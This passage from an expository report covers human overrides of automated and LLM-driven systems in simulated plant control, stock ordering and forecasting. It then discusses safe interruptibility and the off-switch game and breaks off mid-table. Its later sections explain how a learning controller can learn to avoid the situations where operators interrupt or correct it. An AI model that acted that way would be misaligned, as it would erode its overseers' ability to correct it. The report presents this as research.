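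The models intervened needlessly in 40 of 60 episodes, even though they had an exact forecast of how the plant would behave over the next six hours if they left it alone. A human supervisor of such a system would see frequent unnecessary changes and would have trouble spotting the one that mattered.

### Why the checks missed three shutdowns

Three of the 156 episodes ended in an emergency shutdown. In the first, Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed a change in the feed as a sticking valve. It changed the levels in several vessels before switching on the loop that would have helped, and the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model switched on that loop first and kept the plant running.

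The second was an episode that needed no action, but GLM-5.2 took five actions in under six hours, and the stripper ran too low after 16.5 hours. In the third, the same model correctly identified a change in the feed and switched on the right loop. Half an hour later, it wrongly changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, and its next moves overfilled the stripper after 22 hours.

All these actions passed the six-hour simulation check, which compared each proposal with doing nothing. The check rejected proposals that would cause a shutdown within six hours, bring one forward, or take the reactor's pressure or temperature too close to its limit. It required no such margin for the levels in the vessels, which could rise and fall as long as they caused no shutdown in that time. All three failures came from the level in the stripper.

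Good individual checks can add up to a bad result. For example, suppose a buffer tank at the dairy is 50% full and a pump cuts out at 5%. A controller makes one change an hour for five hours, and each change lowers the level by one percentage point an hour for ten hours. The simulation includes the continuing effects of earlier changes, but not later changes.

| Change | Made at hour | Lowest level in the six-hour simulation | Verdict |
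|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 44% | Pass |
| Second | 1 | 37% | Pass |
| Third | 2 | 29% | Pass |
| Fourth | 3 | 20% | Pass |
| Fifth | 4 | 10% | Pass |

The level reaches 5% after about 11 hours. That is more than seven hours after the last change, and the simulation for that change didn't run long enough to show it. A ten-hour simulation would have caught the fifth change, and so would a rule that kept the level above 15%. Either check would also reject some harmless changes, and a longer simulation depends more on the accuracy of the model.

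The check was not responsible for the best model's record either. When Alhazmi removed it and all the fixed limits, Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort still got through all 39 episodes. With them in place, they had rejected only three of its 468 decisions, each for a slightly excessive step. The simulation vetoed two proposals in the whole study, both in the low-effort episode that failed anyway. (Alhazmi's paper also says that the three failed episodes had no rejections, which doesn't fit with this.)

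Alhazmi suggests checking whole sequences of actions, comparing the plant's response with the model's prediction, and handing over to fixed logic or an operator when the two diverge. To enforce restraint, he wants a gate that blocks intervention whenever the plant would stay within its limits and targets without it. A small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios suggests that a strict gate could require much more operator time. The share of time without an operator in charge fell from 100% with no gate to 40.8% with one, or about 20 hours out of 48, so the plant would need someone ready to run it for the other 28.

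These results come from one simulated plant, with no human operators for comparison and no trial on real equipment. The simulation check had access to the exact state of the plant and the disturbance affecting it, which no real control room has. When Alhazmi withheld information about the disturbance in the pilot, the time without an operator fell to 84.5% even without the strict gate. The language models and the check used the same simulator, so an error in it could affect both, much as the stuck gauge at Buncefield gave a false reading to both the staff and the alarms.

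### A distillation column with a rule-based check

A month earlier, Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had tested a language-model agent on a simulated column that separates a liquid into two products. Every five minutes DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed a purity target for each product. A conventional predictive controller then worked out how to reach the targets. Rosenthal compared this arrangement with the same controller working from fixed targets, and scored both by adding up the error in purity over time:

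$$\int |\text{actual purity} - \text{specified purity}| \, dt$$

The agent did better than the conventional controller at bringing the column to its specification from a distant starting point. In the worst 5% of cases, the accumulated error was at least 58.6 for the agent and 162.1 for the conventional controller. But roughly half of the agent's runs on this task didn't finish, so the comparison may overstate its performance. When the column was already on target and only had to withstand disturbances in its feed, the agent's error was about ten times the conventional controller's (3.90 against 0.38). A second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, also had a larger error than conventional control on this task, but at most twice as large.

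Rosenthal then added a check much like Alhazmi's. It copied the state of the column, simulated the agent's proposal for 30 minutes and tested the result against nine limits. If the proposal failed, the check went back to the last targets it had accepted and recorded which limit the proposal had broken. It contained no language model, so anyone could reproduce its decisions.

The check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 318 cases it replaced a poor target with a better one. In 221 it blocked the operator's specification, then restored it because it had no other target to fall back on. The other 51 were first proposals, so the check had no earlier target to return to and the run ended. Fifty of these were also the operator's specification, at an operating point where the agent had otherwise behaved well.

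Most of the blocks occurred because the specification called for a top product of exactly 99% purity, which was also the highest purity the check allowed. When the controller responded to a disturbance, the purity settled above 99% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the check counted that as a violation. This limit accounted for 534 of the 590 blocks. Only 56 blocks had any other cause, so it must have triggered at least 262 of the 318 useful ones. In those cases the check probably helped because its fallback target was better than the agent's, rather than because it could distinguish good proposals from bad.

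Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit, by at least the amount purity normally overshoots. This would lower purity a little but prevent most of the mistaken blocks, though he hasn't tested it. By the same reasoning, a tank at the dairy with a limit of 42 °C shouldn't also have a target of 42 °C.

The check did control the agent's worst recurring failure. In six out of ten runs at one operating point, the agent responded to a disturbance by treating the column's current, worsening purity as its new target, and then followed it further down. The check allowed the first few steps, because each looked stable for the next 30 minutes, and blocked the later ones. This cut the near-worst error from 11.5 to 0.8. But the column stayed off target because the last accepted proposal had already drifted, and in an earlier set of runs the check sometimes blocked the agent's attempts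 to return to the target.

Adding one line to the agent's instructions to clarify the goal reduced these failures from six in ten to none. Written instructions had failed to restrain Alhazmi's models, so the added line probably worked because Rosenthal's agent had misread an ambiguous goal. The check was still needed for mistakes that nobody had thought to cover in the instructions.

Rosenthal recommends leaving steady operation to conventional control, using the agent only for large changes and checking every proposal it makes, but he hasn't built this combination. His results come from a single simulated column and mostly from one language model, and his check, like Alhazmi's, started from a perfect copy of the plant's state. Neither study included human operators for comparison, so neither shows whether an experienced operator with the same limits and forecasts would have done better.

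## Overriding forecasts, stock orders and work schedules

In purchasing and staffing, people usually correct the software by entering a different number. If a planner orders 284 pots where the software proposed 84, the planner gets no immediate feedback, such as an alarm. The result appears days later and is hard to separate from the effects of the weather and everything else that influences sales. A planner can therefore override the software for years without learning whether the changes helped.

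### How the software arrives at an order

A typical ordering program forecasts demand, turns the forecast into a target stock level and orders whatever is missing. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 pots of the dairy's strawberry yoghurt a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and deliveries take three days. Counting today, the stock has to last four days. With average daily demand $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a lead time of $L$ days, a common formula for the target is

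$$\mu(L+1) + z\sigma\sqrt{L+1}$$

If the dairy wants to have enough stock four times in five, the safety factor $z$ is 0.84 and the target is 434 pots. With 150 pots in the fridge and 200 on the way, the software orders 84 pots.

A planner may know that one of these figures is wrong. A promotion could double Saturday's sales, or a street festival could double them at a single shop. If the 200 pots on the way were in a lorry that crashed, the right order is 284. Deleting the lost delivery from the records would be better than only changing the order, because otherwise the software will subtract the same 200 pots again tomorrow.

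Even a simple ordering model needs many facts of this kind. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) list several in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, including whether customers wait or go elsewhere when an item is out of stock, how reliable deliveries are, and how cash and storage limit orders. They point out that much of this information exists only in people's memories and everyday speech.

### Baek and colleagues' test without people

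Language models can supply some of this knowledge. Baek and colleagues first measured how much in 1,320 simulated ordering problems, with no people involved. They generated 720 from ten demand patterns, such as steady sales, sudden jumps and gradual trends, and based the other 600 on sales of 200 H&M fashion products. Deliveries came immediately, after four periods, or after an unpredictable delay. In the unpredictable cases, one order in four never arrived.

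The score was the profit divided by the most that anyone could have earned, by meeting all demand with nothing left over. Losses counted as zero. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

| Who sets the order | All 1,320 problems | The 440 with unpredictable deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Model forecasts, formula sets the order | 0.501 | 0.218 |
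| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.385 |

The formula kept counting lost orders as if they were on their way, so it ordered too little. A model that made the final decision could stop counting them. When deliveries were reliable, it worked best for the model to forecast demand and the formula to calculate the order, because the model was good at spotting changes in demand but poor at the arithmetic of stock in transit.

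The model also mistook random variation for real change. In one problem, demand varied randomly around 100 and reached 145 by chance. Gemini treated this as a lasting rise and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, but demand was 115, then 89. On problems with steady demand and reliable deliveries, the formula alone scored 0.802 and the model alone 0.653.

The advantage with lost orders also depended on the model. On the H&M products, GPT-5 Mini did worse than the formula at two of the three cost settings when deliveries were unpredictable.

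### Sixty-nine people and three arrangements

Baek and colleagues then ran the classroom game in which people did better with the final say than with occasional advice. Each player had three products: swimwear that arrived at once, a blazer that took one period to arrive, and trousers whose orders had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. Players used a different arrangement for each product, in a random order. Two of the arrangements included a language model, and in the third the player saw only the formula's recommendation before deciding.

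| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.482 |
| The same, with advice from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula and model recommend, person decides | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision also improved on the formula when they had no help from a language model. The gap between the model alone and the model with occasional advice is so small that it could be due to chance, so the advice may not have done harm.

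The players changed the model's orders in response to what they noticed. In the trousers game, they ordered far more than it recommended in the later periods, because it had sometimes failed to write off lost orders. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached. They also tended to override the model just after a jump in demand.

Players who could only advise the model noticed similar things. One told it to "ignore the in-transit inventory", which was good advice for the trousers. But players could give advice only at the scheduled pauses, and the model still had to turn it into a quantity. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model or more frequent advice could narrow or even reverse the gap.

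A better average doesn't prove that any individual gained from working with the model. Weak players might simply copy it while strong players ignore it, which would raise the average without anyone beating both their own unaided score and the model's. Let $a$ be the better of those two scores and $b$ the person's score when working with the model. Baek and colleagues prove that the share of people who gain is at least the largest value, over all scores $t$, of

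$$P(a \le t) - P(b \le t)$$

For example, suppose 80% of people would score no more than 0.5 on the first measure, but only 20% score that low when working with the model. Then at least 60% must have gained. The estimated minimum was 60.5% for the swimwear, 30.2% for the blazer and 35.9% for the trousers. There were so few players that the true minimum for the blazer could be anywhere from 12% to 58%.

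These results weaken Bainbridge's argument that people have no good reason to overrule a better decision-maker. The players had the same figures as the model and still improved its orders, apparently because they made different mistakes from the model.

Playing was voluntary and anonymous and didn't affect grades, so players had little to lose from a bad order. They also couldn't call a supplier or hear about a promotion from a colleague. The game therefore can't show how much private knowledge is worth, and it may underestimate what an experienced planner adds. Field studies are better evidence on both points, though most predate language models.

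### Forecast adjustments in four companies

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They compared the software's forecasts, before and after people changed them, with actual sales. The food company's staff changed 91% of forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters changed about 8%, but they handled over 26,000 a week.

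With the retailer left out, the changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Some changes were very useful but many were useless, so the overall gain was modest. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that people sometimes made small changes just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts that came up early, before they got tired.

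Reductions also helped more than increases. Over a third of the increases at the three companies were in the wrong direction, which always makes a forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that human changes would have cut the error by more than 20 points, instead of 3.6, if the companies had allowed only reductions.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) confirmed the main pattern in a fuller analysis. The changes to forecasts improved average accuracy in three of the four companies, but small changes often reduced it.

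The exception was the retailer, where increases raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent empty shelves, which is more than the shop expects to sell. If the software forecasts sales of 500 and someone enters 550 to leave a margin, the 550 counts as a bad forecast even if it is a sensible amount to stock. The company had never defined "forecast", so other managers could easily have misread the figures too.

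More recent evidence is less favourable to the forecasters. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues, and there was little evidence that they made good use of information the software lacked. This is a serious problem because such information is the usual justification for letting people change forecasts.

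### Car-parts merchants who overruled the software

Comparing forecasts with sales shows whether a change was accurate, but a company also needs to know whether the change made money. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested this at an American car-parts retailer. Its software selected slow-selling products to remove from each store. The merchants, who decided what the stores stocked, rejected more than half of the software's selections.

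George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how a retailer followed merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The test lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Profit was 5.77% lower in the stores where the retailer followed the overrides.

But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. New parts have little sales history for software to learn from, while merchants hear from suppliers which parts car dealers are buying. Most of the range was older parts, for which the software did better, so the overrides reduced profit overall.

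A second experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports that merchants raised profit by 4.92% when they could change the forecast that went into the stock software. In the first experiment, merchants replaced the software's final decision, while in the second they corrected one of its inputs and let the software do the calculation. Language models also did better at forecasting than at calculating orders when deliveries were reliable. Correcting an input seems a sensible place to start, although the two experiments differed in other ways too and so don't prove that it is always better.

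In the web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele work out when a change reduces error. For a single forecast the rule is simple. If the software forecasts 500 and sales are 600, any increase of less than 200 helps, and anything larger overshoots so far that the error grows. Over many forecasts, if $e$ is the software's error and $c$ is the person's change, the variance of the error changes by

$$\text{Var}(c) + 2\,\text{Cov}(e, c)$$

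The first term is the extra variation that people introduce by making changes. The second is negative if they tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. The merchants' figures were

$$2{,}361 - 2 \times 2{,}065 = -1{,}769$$

so they removed more error than they added. A merchant with real private knowledge can still make forecasts worse if the changes are too large or too many of them rest on nothing.

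Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by the gross margin each had earned the year before. The top fifth accounted for about 97% of the net profit gain from human changes, while in part of the lower half the changes reduced profit. Yet merchants had changed about 80% of the forecasts for established products, whether those products earned much or little. They could probably have made more money with fewer changes by concentrating on the products with the highest gross margins.

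### Store managers, packers and price setters

A store manager may override an order for reasons unrelated to demand. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) covers 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets. Managers regularly brought the automatic orders forward. The system was designed to minimise the costs it measured, but managers could have other incentives. For example, a manager might order yoghurt for Thursday because nobody has time to fill shelves on Saturday. This would look like a mistake in a report on stock costs, but it could save money if the software had left out labour costs.

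Some changes are harder to explain. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), another field experiment, found that managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, based on data from a large retailer, reports that overrides helped when there was little sales history or a lot of uncertainty. They could do harm when others pressured managers or when managers' incentives conflicted with the company's.

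People also override more when they have too much to check. IESE Business School describes a study of seven sales campaigns at the fashion chain Zara, in which most managers were more likely to reject the software's suggested prices when they had too many to review. Zara then gave managers a clearer view of the revenue they had earned, and those who had overridden the most began to follow the software more.

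If people keep making the same change, the company can alter the software to allow for it. Baek and colleagues cite a large field experiment by Sun and colleagues (2022) on how warehouse workers pack orders. It showed the value of an algorithm that predicted where packers would depart from its instructions and adjusted for this. If packers always choose a larger box for awkward items, for instance, the software could suggest the larger box so that they don't have to correct it.

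### Amazon's staffing software

Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report on internal Amazon documents. The documents describe a tool that checks staffing about every three minutes and suggests moving workers from overstaffed areas to busier ones. They projected savings of nearly seven million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called those figures inaccurate and said that managers stayed in charge.

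In July 2026 Business Insider reported that warehouse managers were resisting an AI staffing system, which may or may not be the same tool. Fadilpasic (2026) writes in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* that managers repeatedly overrode its recommendations and found "loopholes" that let them add staff hours. Some asked their superiors to switch off the staffing controls, which suggests that managers could override individual recommendations but couldn't switch off the controls themselves.

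The managers feared that the software would leave their areas short of people, and said it didn't account for urgency. They may have been right about particular shifts. But staffing differs from ordering yoghurt, because a manager who keeps five extra people in packing may be keeping them from loading, where they are needed more. The packing manager sees the benefit, while someone else has to deal with the shortage. Fadilpasic reports that constant overrides seemed to keep the system from working properly, and that Amazon concluded it couldn't save as much as expected if managers didn't follow it.

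Neither account compares shifts in which managers followed the software with similar shifts in which they didn't. The number of overrides shows that managers distrusted the system, but not whether they or the software made better use of the staff.

### Measuring what an override is worth

A company can start by recording both the software's original number and the person's. For a forecast, it then compares both with what happened. Planners call the improvement in accuracy "forecast value added". If the software forecast 500 units, the planner changed this to 580 and customers wanted 600, the planner reduced the error from 100 units to 20, so the forecast value added was 80 units.

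Judging an order by how closely it matches demand can be misleading. Suppose a shop has no yoghurt left and must order enough for one day. The software proposes 100 pots and a planner raises this to 140. Each sale earns 40 cents and each leftover pot costs 10 cents.

| Pots customers want | Profit with 100 pots | Profit with 140 pots | Value of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | €35 | €31 | −€4 |
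| 118 | €40 | €45 | +€5 |
| 130 | €40 | €51 | +€11 |

When customers want 118 pots, the software's order is closer to demand than the planner's, but the planner's order earns more because running out is expensive. The 2025 experiment on forecast inputs also found that greater accuracy does not always bring higher profit. If the dairy rewarded planners for accuracy alone, it would discourage some of their most profitable overrides.

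This calculation fails when a planner cuts an order and the shop sells out. If the planner reduces 100 pots to 60 and all 60 sell, the till doesn't record how many more customers wanted one. The cut saved €4 in leftovers if nobody else did, but lost €16 in sales if 40 more did.

Planners tend to override the difficult orders, so those orders could have worse results than the unchanged ones even if every override was an improvement. A fair comparison needs cases in which a planner asked for a change and the company decided at random not to make it. Kesavan and Kushwaha created such cases by ignoring the merchants' overrides in randomly chosen stores.

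The dairy could run a similar test by sending the software's order for a random half of the lines that planners change. Suppose profit on these lines has a standard deviation of €10 and the dairy wants to detect an average effect of 50 cents. If it wants the effect to be twice the uncertainty in the comparison, each half needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2 \times 10}{0.5}\right)^2 = 3{,}200 \text{ lines}$$

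With 400 overrides a day, the test would take 16 days. But today's order affects tomorrow's stock, so the dairy would do better to assign whole shops to each half. The test should then take longer, because orders from the same shop tend to rise and fall together.

Some overrides should be left out of such a test, because including them would mean sending 600 pots to a closed shop or restoring an order that a planner cancelled because the yoghurt was contaminated. Leaving them out makes overrides look less valuable than they are. The test also doesn't cover wrong orders that planners let through, a mistake that automation bias makes more likely.

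The average doesn't show which kinds of changes help. The car-parts merchants, for example, lost money overall but did very well with new products. The dairy would learn more by separating large changes from small ones, increases from reductions, and new products from old, and by asking planners to give a reason for each change. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. With good records, the dairy might find that changes usually improve an order when the planner's reason is "supplier told me" but not when it is "looks low".

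A company could then block the kinds of override that tend to lose money. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, describes a field experiment that selectively blocked people's price changes, with 32,000 products in 12 countries. They report that blocking the changes a forecast had marked as likely to do badly raised profits significantly. The company chose those changes because they looked bad, so the result doesn't mean that price changes by people are bad in general.

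Blocking also takes authority away from people, because a model determines which of their corrections take effect. Its forecast could be wrong just when a planner knows something new. A gentler version would let an override that looks unprofitable go through if the planner still wants it and a second planner agrees. This would take some time and let through a few bad orders, but the planners could still stop an order for 60,000 pots, even if nothing like it had happened during the test.

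## What the system does after it is corrected

After a planner overrides an order, the ordering software compares the stock with the same target at its next review and calculates another order, which may undo the planner's change. Delays can also turn one change into larger swings further up the supply chain. A system that learns from experience or plans ahead may score better by avoiding correction than by accepting it.

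### A stock rule that restores the cut

In its simplest form, the ordering rule from the last section is:

$$\text{order} = \text{target} - \text{stock position}$$

The stock position is everything on the shelf or on the way, minus anything the shop owes customers. Suppose a shop has a target of 1,000 pots and a stock position of 600, so the software proposes an order of 400. A planner thinks this is too much and cuts it to 100. Customers buy 50 pots before the next order.

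| | Planner leaves the order alone | Planner cuts the order |
|---|---|---|
| Stock position at the start | 600 | 600 |
| First order | 400 | 100 |
| Stock position after 50 sales | 950 | 650 |
| Second order | 50 | 350 |
| Total ordered | 450 | 450 |

The second order replaces the 50 pots sold and adds back the 300 that the planner removed, so the override only delayed those 300 pots by one order.

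Sometimes the planner only needs a delay, for example if the shop's fridge is full until tomorrow. But if the shop is losing customers to a new supermarket, the planner will have to make the same correction again. The rule works the same way in both cases because it contains no record of why the order was small.

To keep the stock position near 600 pots, the planner would have to replace an order of 400 with one of 50 every day. On the planner's first day off, the software would order the full 400. Lowering the target to 700 works better. The software then orders 100 pots the first time and 50 a day after that, as long as sales stay at 50 a day.

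A fixed limit also lasts, but only if it limits the right quantity. If the planner caps each order at 100 pots, the stock position still rises, though more slowly, by 50 a day, and the seventh order brings it to 1,000. A cap of 700 on the stock position itself would prevent this.

Many programs recalculate the target from a forecast, so a target that someone typed in may disappear overnight. The planner then has to correct the forecast, and even that can wear off. A common method, exponential smoothing, updates the forecast like this:

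$$\text{new forecast} = \lambda \times \text{latest demand} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{old forecast}$$

After $n$ updates, a fraction $(1-\lambda)^n$ of a manual change is left. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, daily updates leave about a third after five days and a tenth after ten. This is sensible when the sales figures are a better guide than the planner, but it causes problems when the planner has lowered the forecast for roadworks that start in two weeks, because most of the correction will be gone before they begin. The software needs to store such an adjustment separately, with a start and an end date.

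The same thing happens in the factory, where a temperature loop in automatic mode soon reverses a manual change to the steam valve unless the operator also changes the setpoint. In both cases, a correction lasts only if it changes the system's target, forecast or limit.

### How delay amplifies a correction

The planner's cut also affects the dairy, which receives orders of 100 and 350 from the shop instead of 400 and 50. If the dairy's purchasing software forecasts from incoming orders, it will record a fall in demand followed by a rise, even though customers bought the same amount of yoghurt throughout. The dairy's orders to its suppliers will then swing more than the shop's did. This growth in swings from one stage of the supply chain to the next is called the bullwhip effect.

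Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how large the effect must be for a common ordering method. The business forecasts demand by averaging it over the last $p$ periods and sets its target at $L$ times that average. $L$ is the lead time plus the one period between orders, so $L = 2$ means a lead time of one period.

Each period, the latest demand $D$ enters the average and the oldest, $D_{\text{old}}$, drops out. This changes the target by $L/p$ times the difference between them. The order has to replace what customers took and also move the stock to the new target:

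$$q = D + \frac{L}{p}\,(D - D_{\text{old}}) = \left(1 + \frac{L}{p}\right)D - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{\text{old}}$$

If demand in one period is independent of demand in another, squaring and adding the two coefficients gives the variance of orders relative to the variance of demand:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(D)} \ge 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

With $L = 2$ and $p = 4$, orders vary at least $1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5$ times as much as demand. This is a minimum because the variation increases further if the software keeps recalculating the safety stock.

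Because of the planner's cut, the shop's orders were 300 pots below normal and then 300 above. By the same formula, the dairy's orders to its supplier will be 450 pots' worth below normal and then 450 above. Four periods after each of these swings, the unusual figure drops out of the average and shifts the dairy's order by 150 pots' worth in the opposite direction, so a single override at one shop changes four of the dairy's orders.

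| Minimum ratio of order variance to demand variance | Average of 4 periods | Average of 10 periods | Average of 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 2$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| $L = 5$ | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| $L = 13$ | 28.6 | 7.0 | 3.1 |

The bottom row is for weekly orders with a lead time of 12 weeks. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), which presents a simulator for semiconductor supply chains, says that chip factories often need at least that long, and that this is the main reason the bullwhip effect is much stronger in those supply chains than in consumer goods. Averaging over more periods makes orders vary less, but the forecast then takes longer to reflect a real change in demand.

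The ratio grows with each further stage. *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, a lecture by Simchi-Levi, who co-wrote the paper, shows that the minimum ratios multiply when each business forecasts only from the orders it receives. Three stages with a ratio of 2.5 each produce a ratio of at least 15.6. If the shop passes on its forecast of customer demand and every stage uses it, the ratio falls to 8.5, so sharing the forecast reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Sharing is especially useful after an override, because suppliers who forecast from customer sales won't mistake a planner's cut for a loss of customers.

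The calculation assumes that average demand is steady and that a business can return excess stock for free, so real figures will differ. Lead times also vary in practice, and *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2017) extends the analysis to businesses that have to estimate them as well as demand.

An ordering rule that closes only part of the gap between stock and target each time can reduce the swings. If it closes half, the system reorders the 300 pots that the planner cut in batches of 150, then 75, and so on. This gives the planner a few more days to correct the target, but if the cut was a mistake, the shop will stay short for longer.

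### Language models in the Beer Game

The formulas describe software that always makes the same decision from the same figures, but language models can make different decisions each time. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested how this variation affects a supply chain. They used the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case on back order costs 1.00.

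Language-model agents took all four roles. For comparison, the researchers had results from more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams. In the best setup, the agents' costs over 20 weeks averaged 652, against 3,207 for the students, which is a saving of 80%. (The text credits this to the small model Qwen-3 4B, while the results table names an older Qwen model.)

The student average is a rather easy standard to beat, because a few teams did very badly. The 11 teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, after the researchers excluded one team that reached 208,920. The median team's cost was 1,735, and the saving compared with that was about 62%. The best students nearly matched the best agents.

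The agents' results also varied widely between identical games. Long and colleagues ran each model through 30 games of 25 weeks, with the same instructions and customer demand. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst game. The retailer's orders hardly differed between games, but the differences grew towards the factory and as the weeks passed. The differences remained when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused them. Long and colleagues call this growing spread "agent bullwhip".

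Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer barely helped. The model was making systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and overlooking beer already on the way, so asking again mostly produced the same mistakes.

The paper's mathematics also implies that, in a simplified supply chain that follows the stock rule, random one-off deviations add at least twice their own variance to the orders of the business where they occur, because the rule reverses each one in the next order. Every later stage then amplifies them. Long and colleagues were considering erratic models, but a planner's overrides would enter the equations in the same way. Frequent small changes with no clear purpose could therefore disturb suppliers more than they help the shop.

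A budget limit worked much better than repeated questions. It blocked any order that would take an agent's total spending above a fixed amount, which in one version was twice the total customer demand. Further training worked better still. The researchers used simulated games to train Qwen-3 4B to favour decisions that led to lower costs.

| Qwen-3 4B, 30 games of 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Worst game |
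|---|---|---|---|
| Without changes | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With a budget limit | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| With further training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The training needed information from the whole supply chain. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each business on that business's own costs, the agents did worse than the untrained model. Real suppliers and shops may be unwilling to share their costs, so the budget limit is easier to adopt. But in a real business, someone has to choose the limit without knowing total demand in advance. A limit that is too high does little, and one that is too low stops the agent from responding to a real increase in demand.

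Changing the instructions was less dependable. Long and colleagues replaced the general aim of minimising total costs with one that named the costs of stock and unfilled orders. This reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%, but GPT-5 mini's average cost rose from 2,142 to 2,620 in the 20-week game. A company that corrects an agent by rewriting its goal would need to test the new wording on the model it uses, and test it again when the supplier replaces the model.

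### Learning from being interrupted

Interrupting a system during training can also teach it to avoid the work that gets interrupted. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The average reward for working outside is therefore 0.5, even before counting travel time. The robot learns to stay inside, although the warehouse needs the outdoor work more and the person only meant to keep the robot dry.

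Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns, so that it ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

Suppose a learned controller at the dairy is deciding whether to speed up a filling line. The faster line is worth 10 points in future rewards if operators leave it alone and 2 if they slow it down, and the controller values rewards one step ahead at 90%. Two standard learning methods treat an operator's intervention differently:

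- Q-learning assumes that the best available action will come next. It gives speeding up a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, whatever the operator does.
- Sarsa uses the action that actually came next. If operators slow the line half the time, the average value is 0.9 × (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5.4.

If keeping the line slow is worth 7, the Sarsa controller learns to avoid the speeds at which operators step in, but the Q-learning controller doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

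The conditions are demanding. The system must face a finite number of situations, be able to get from any one to any other, and go on trying every action in each of them. Because constant interruptions could prevent this, the proof allows the stop button to fail some of the time. In one version, the button works with probability

$$1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the system has been in that situation and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the button works 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. No factory would accept that in an emergency stop. A button that always works is obviously better for the people standing next to the machine, but the guarantee about learning may then no longer apply.

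The result also assumes that the designers chose the right reward, but operators often intervene because the reward is wrong. For example, a safely interruptible controller might earn points for every pot filled. If the operator slows the line because the lids are coming loose, the controller will speed up again as soon as the operator leaves, because the theory requires it to learn nothing from the interruption.

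Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their approach works for methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Long and colleagues used such a method to train Qwen-3 4B further, so Orseau and Armstrong's proof doesn't cover that training.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues took the opposite approach by treating a correction as information. In their model, a machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

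For example, a dairy's ordering agent might be considering a large purchase of strawberries. It calculates a 60% chance that the purchase will gain the dairy €1,000 and a 40% chance that it will lose €1,000, because the dairy may be about to drop the strawberry flavour. The planner knows whether the dairy is about to drop it.

| The agent's choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
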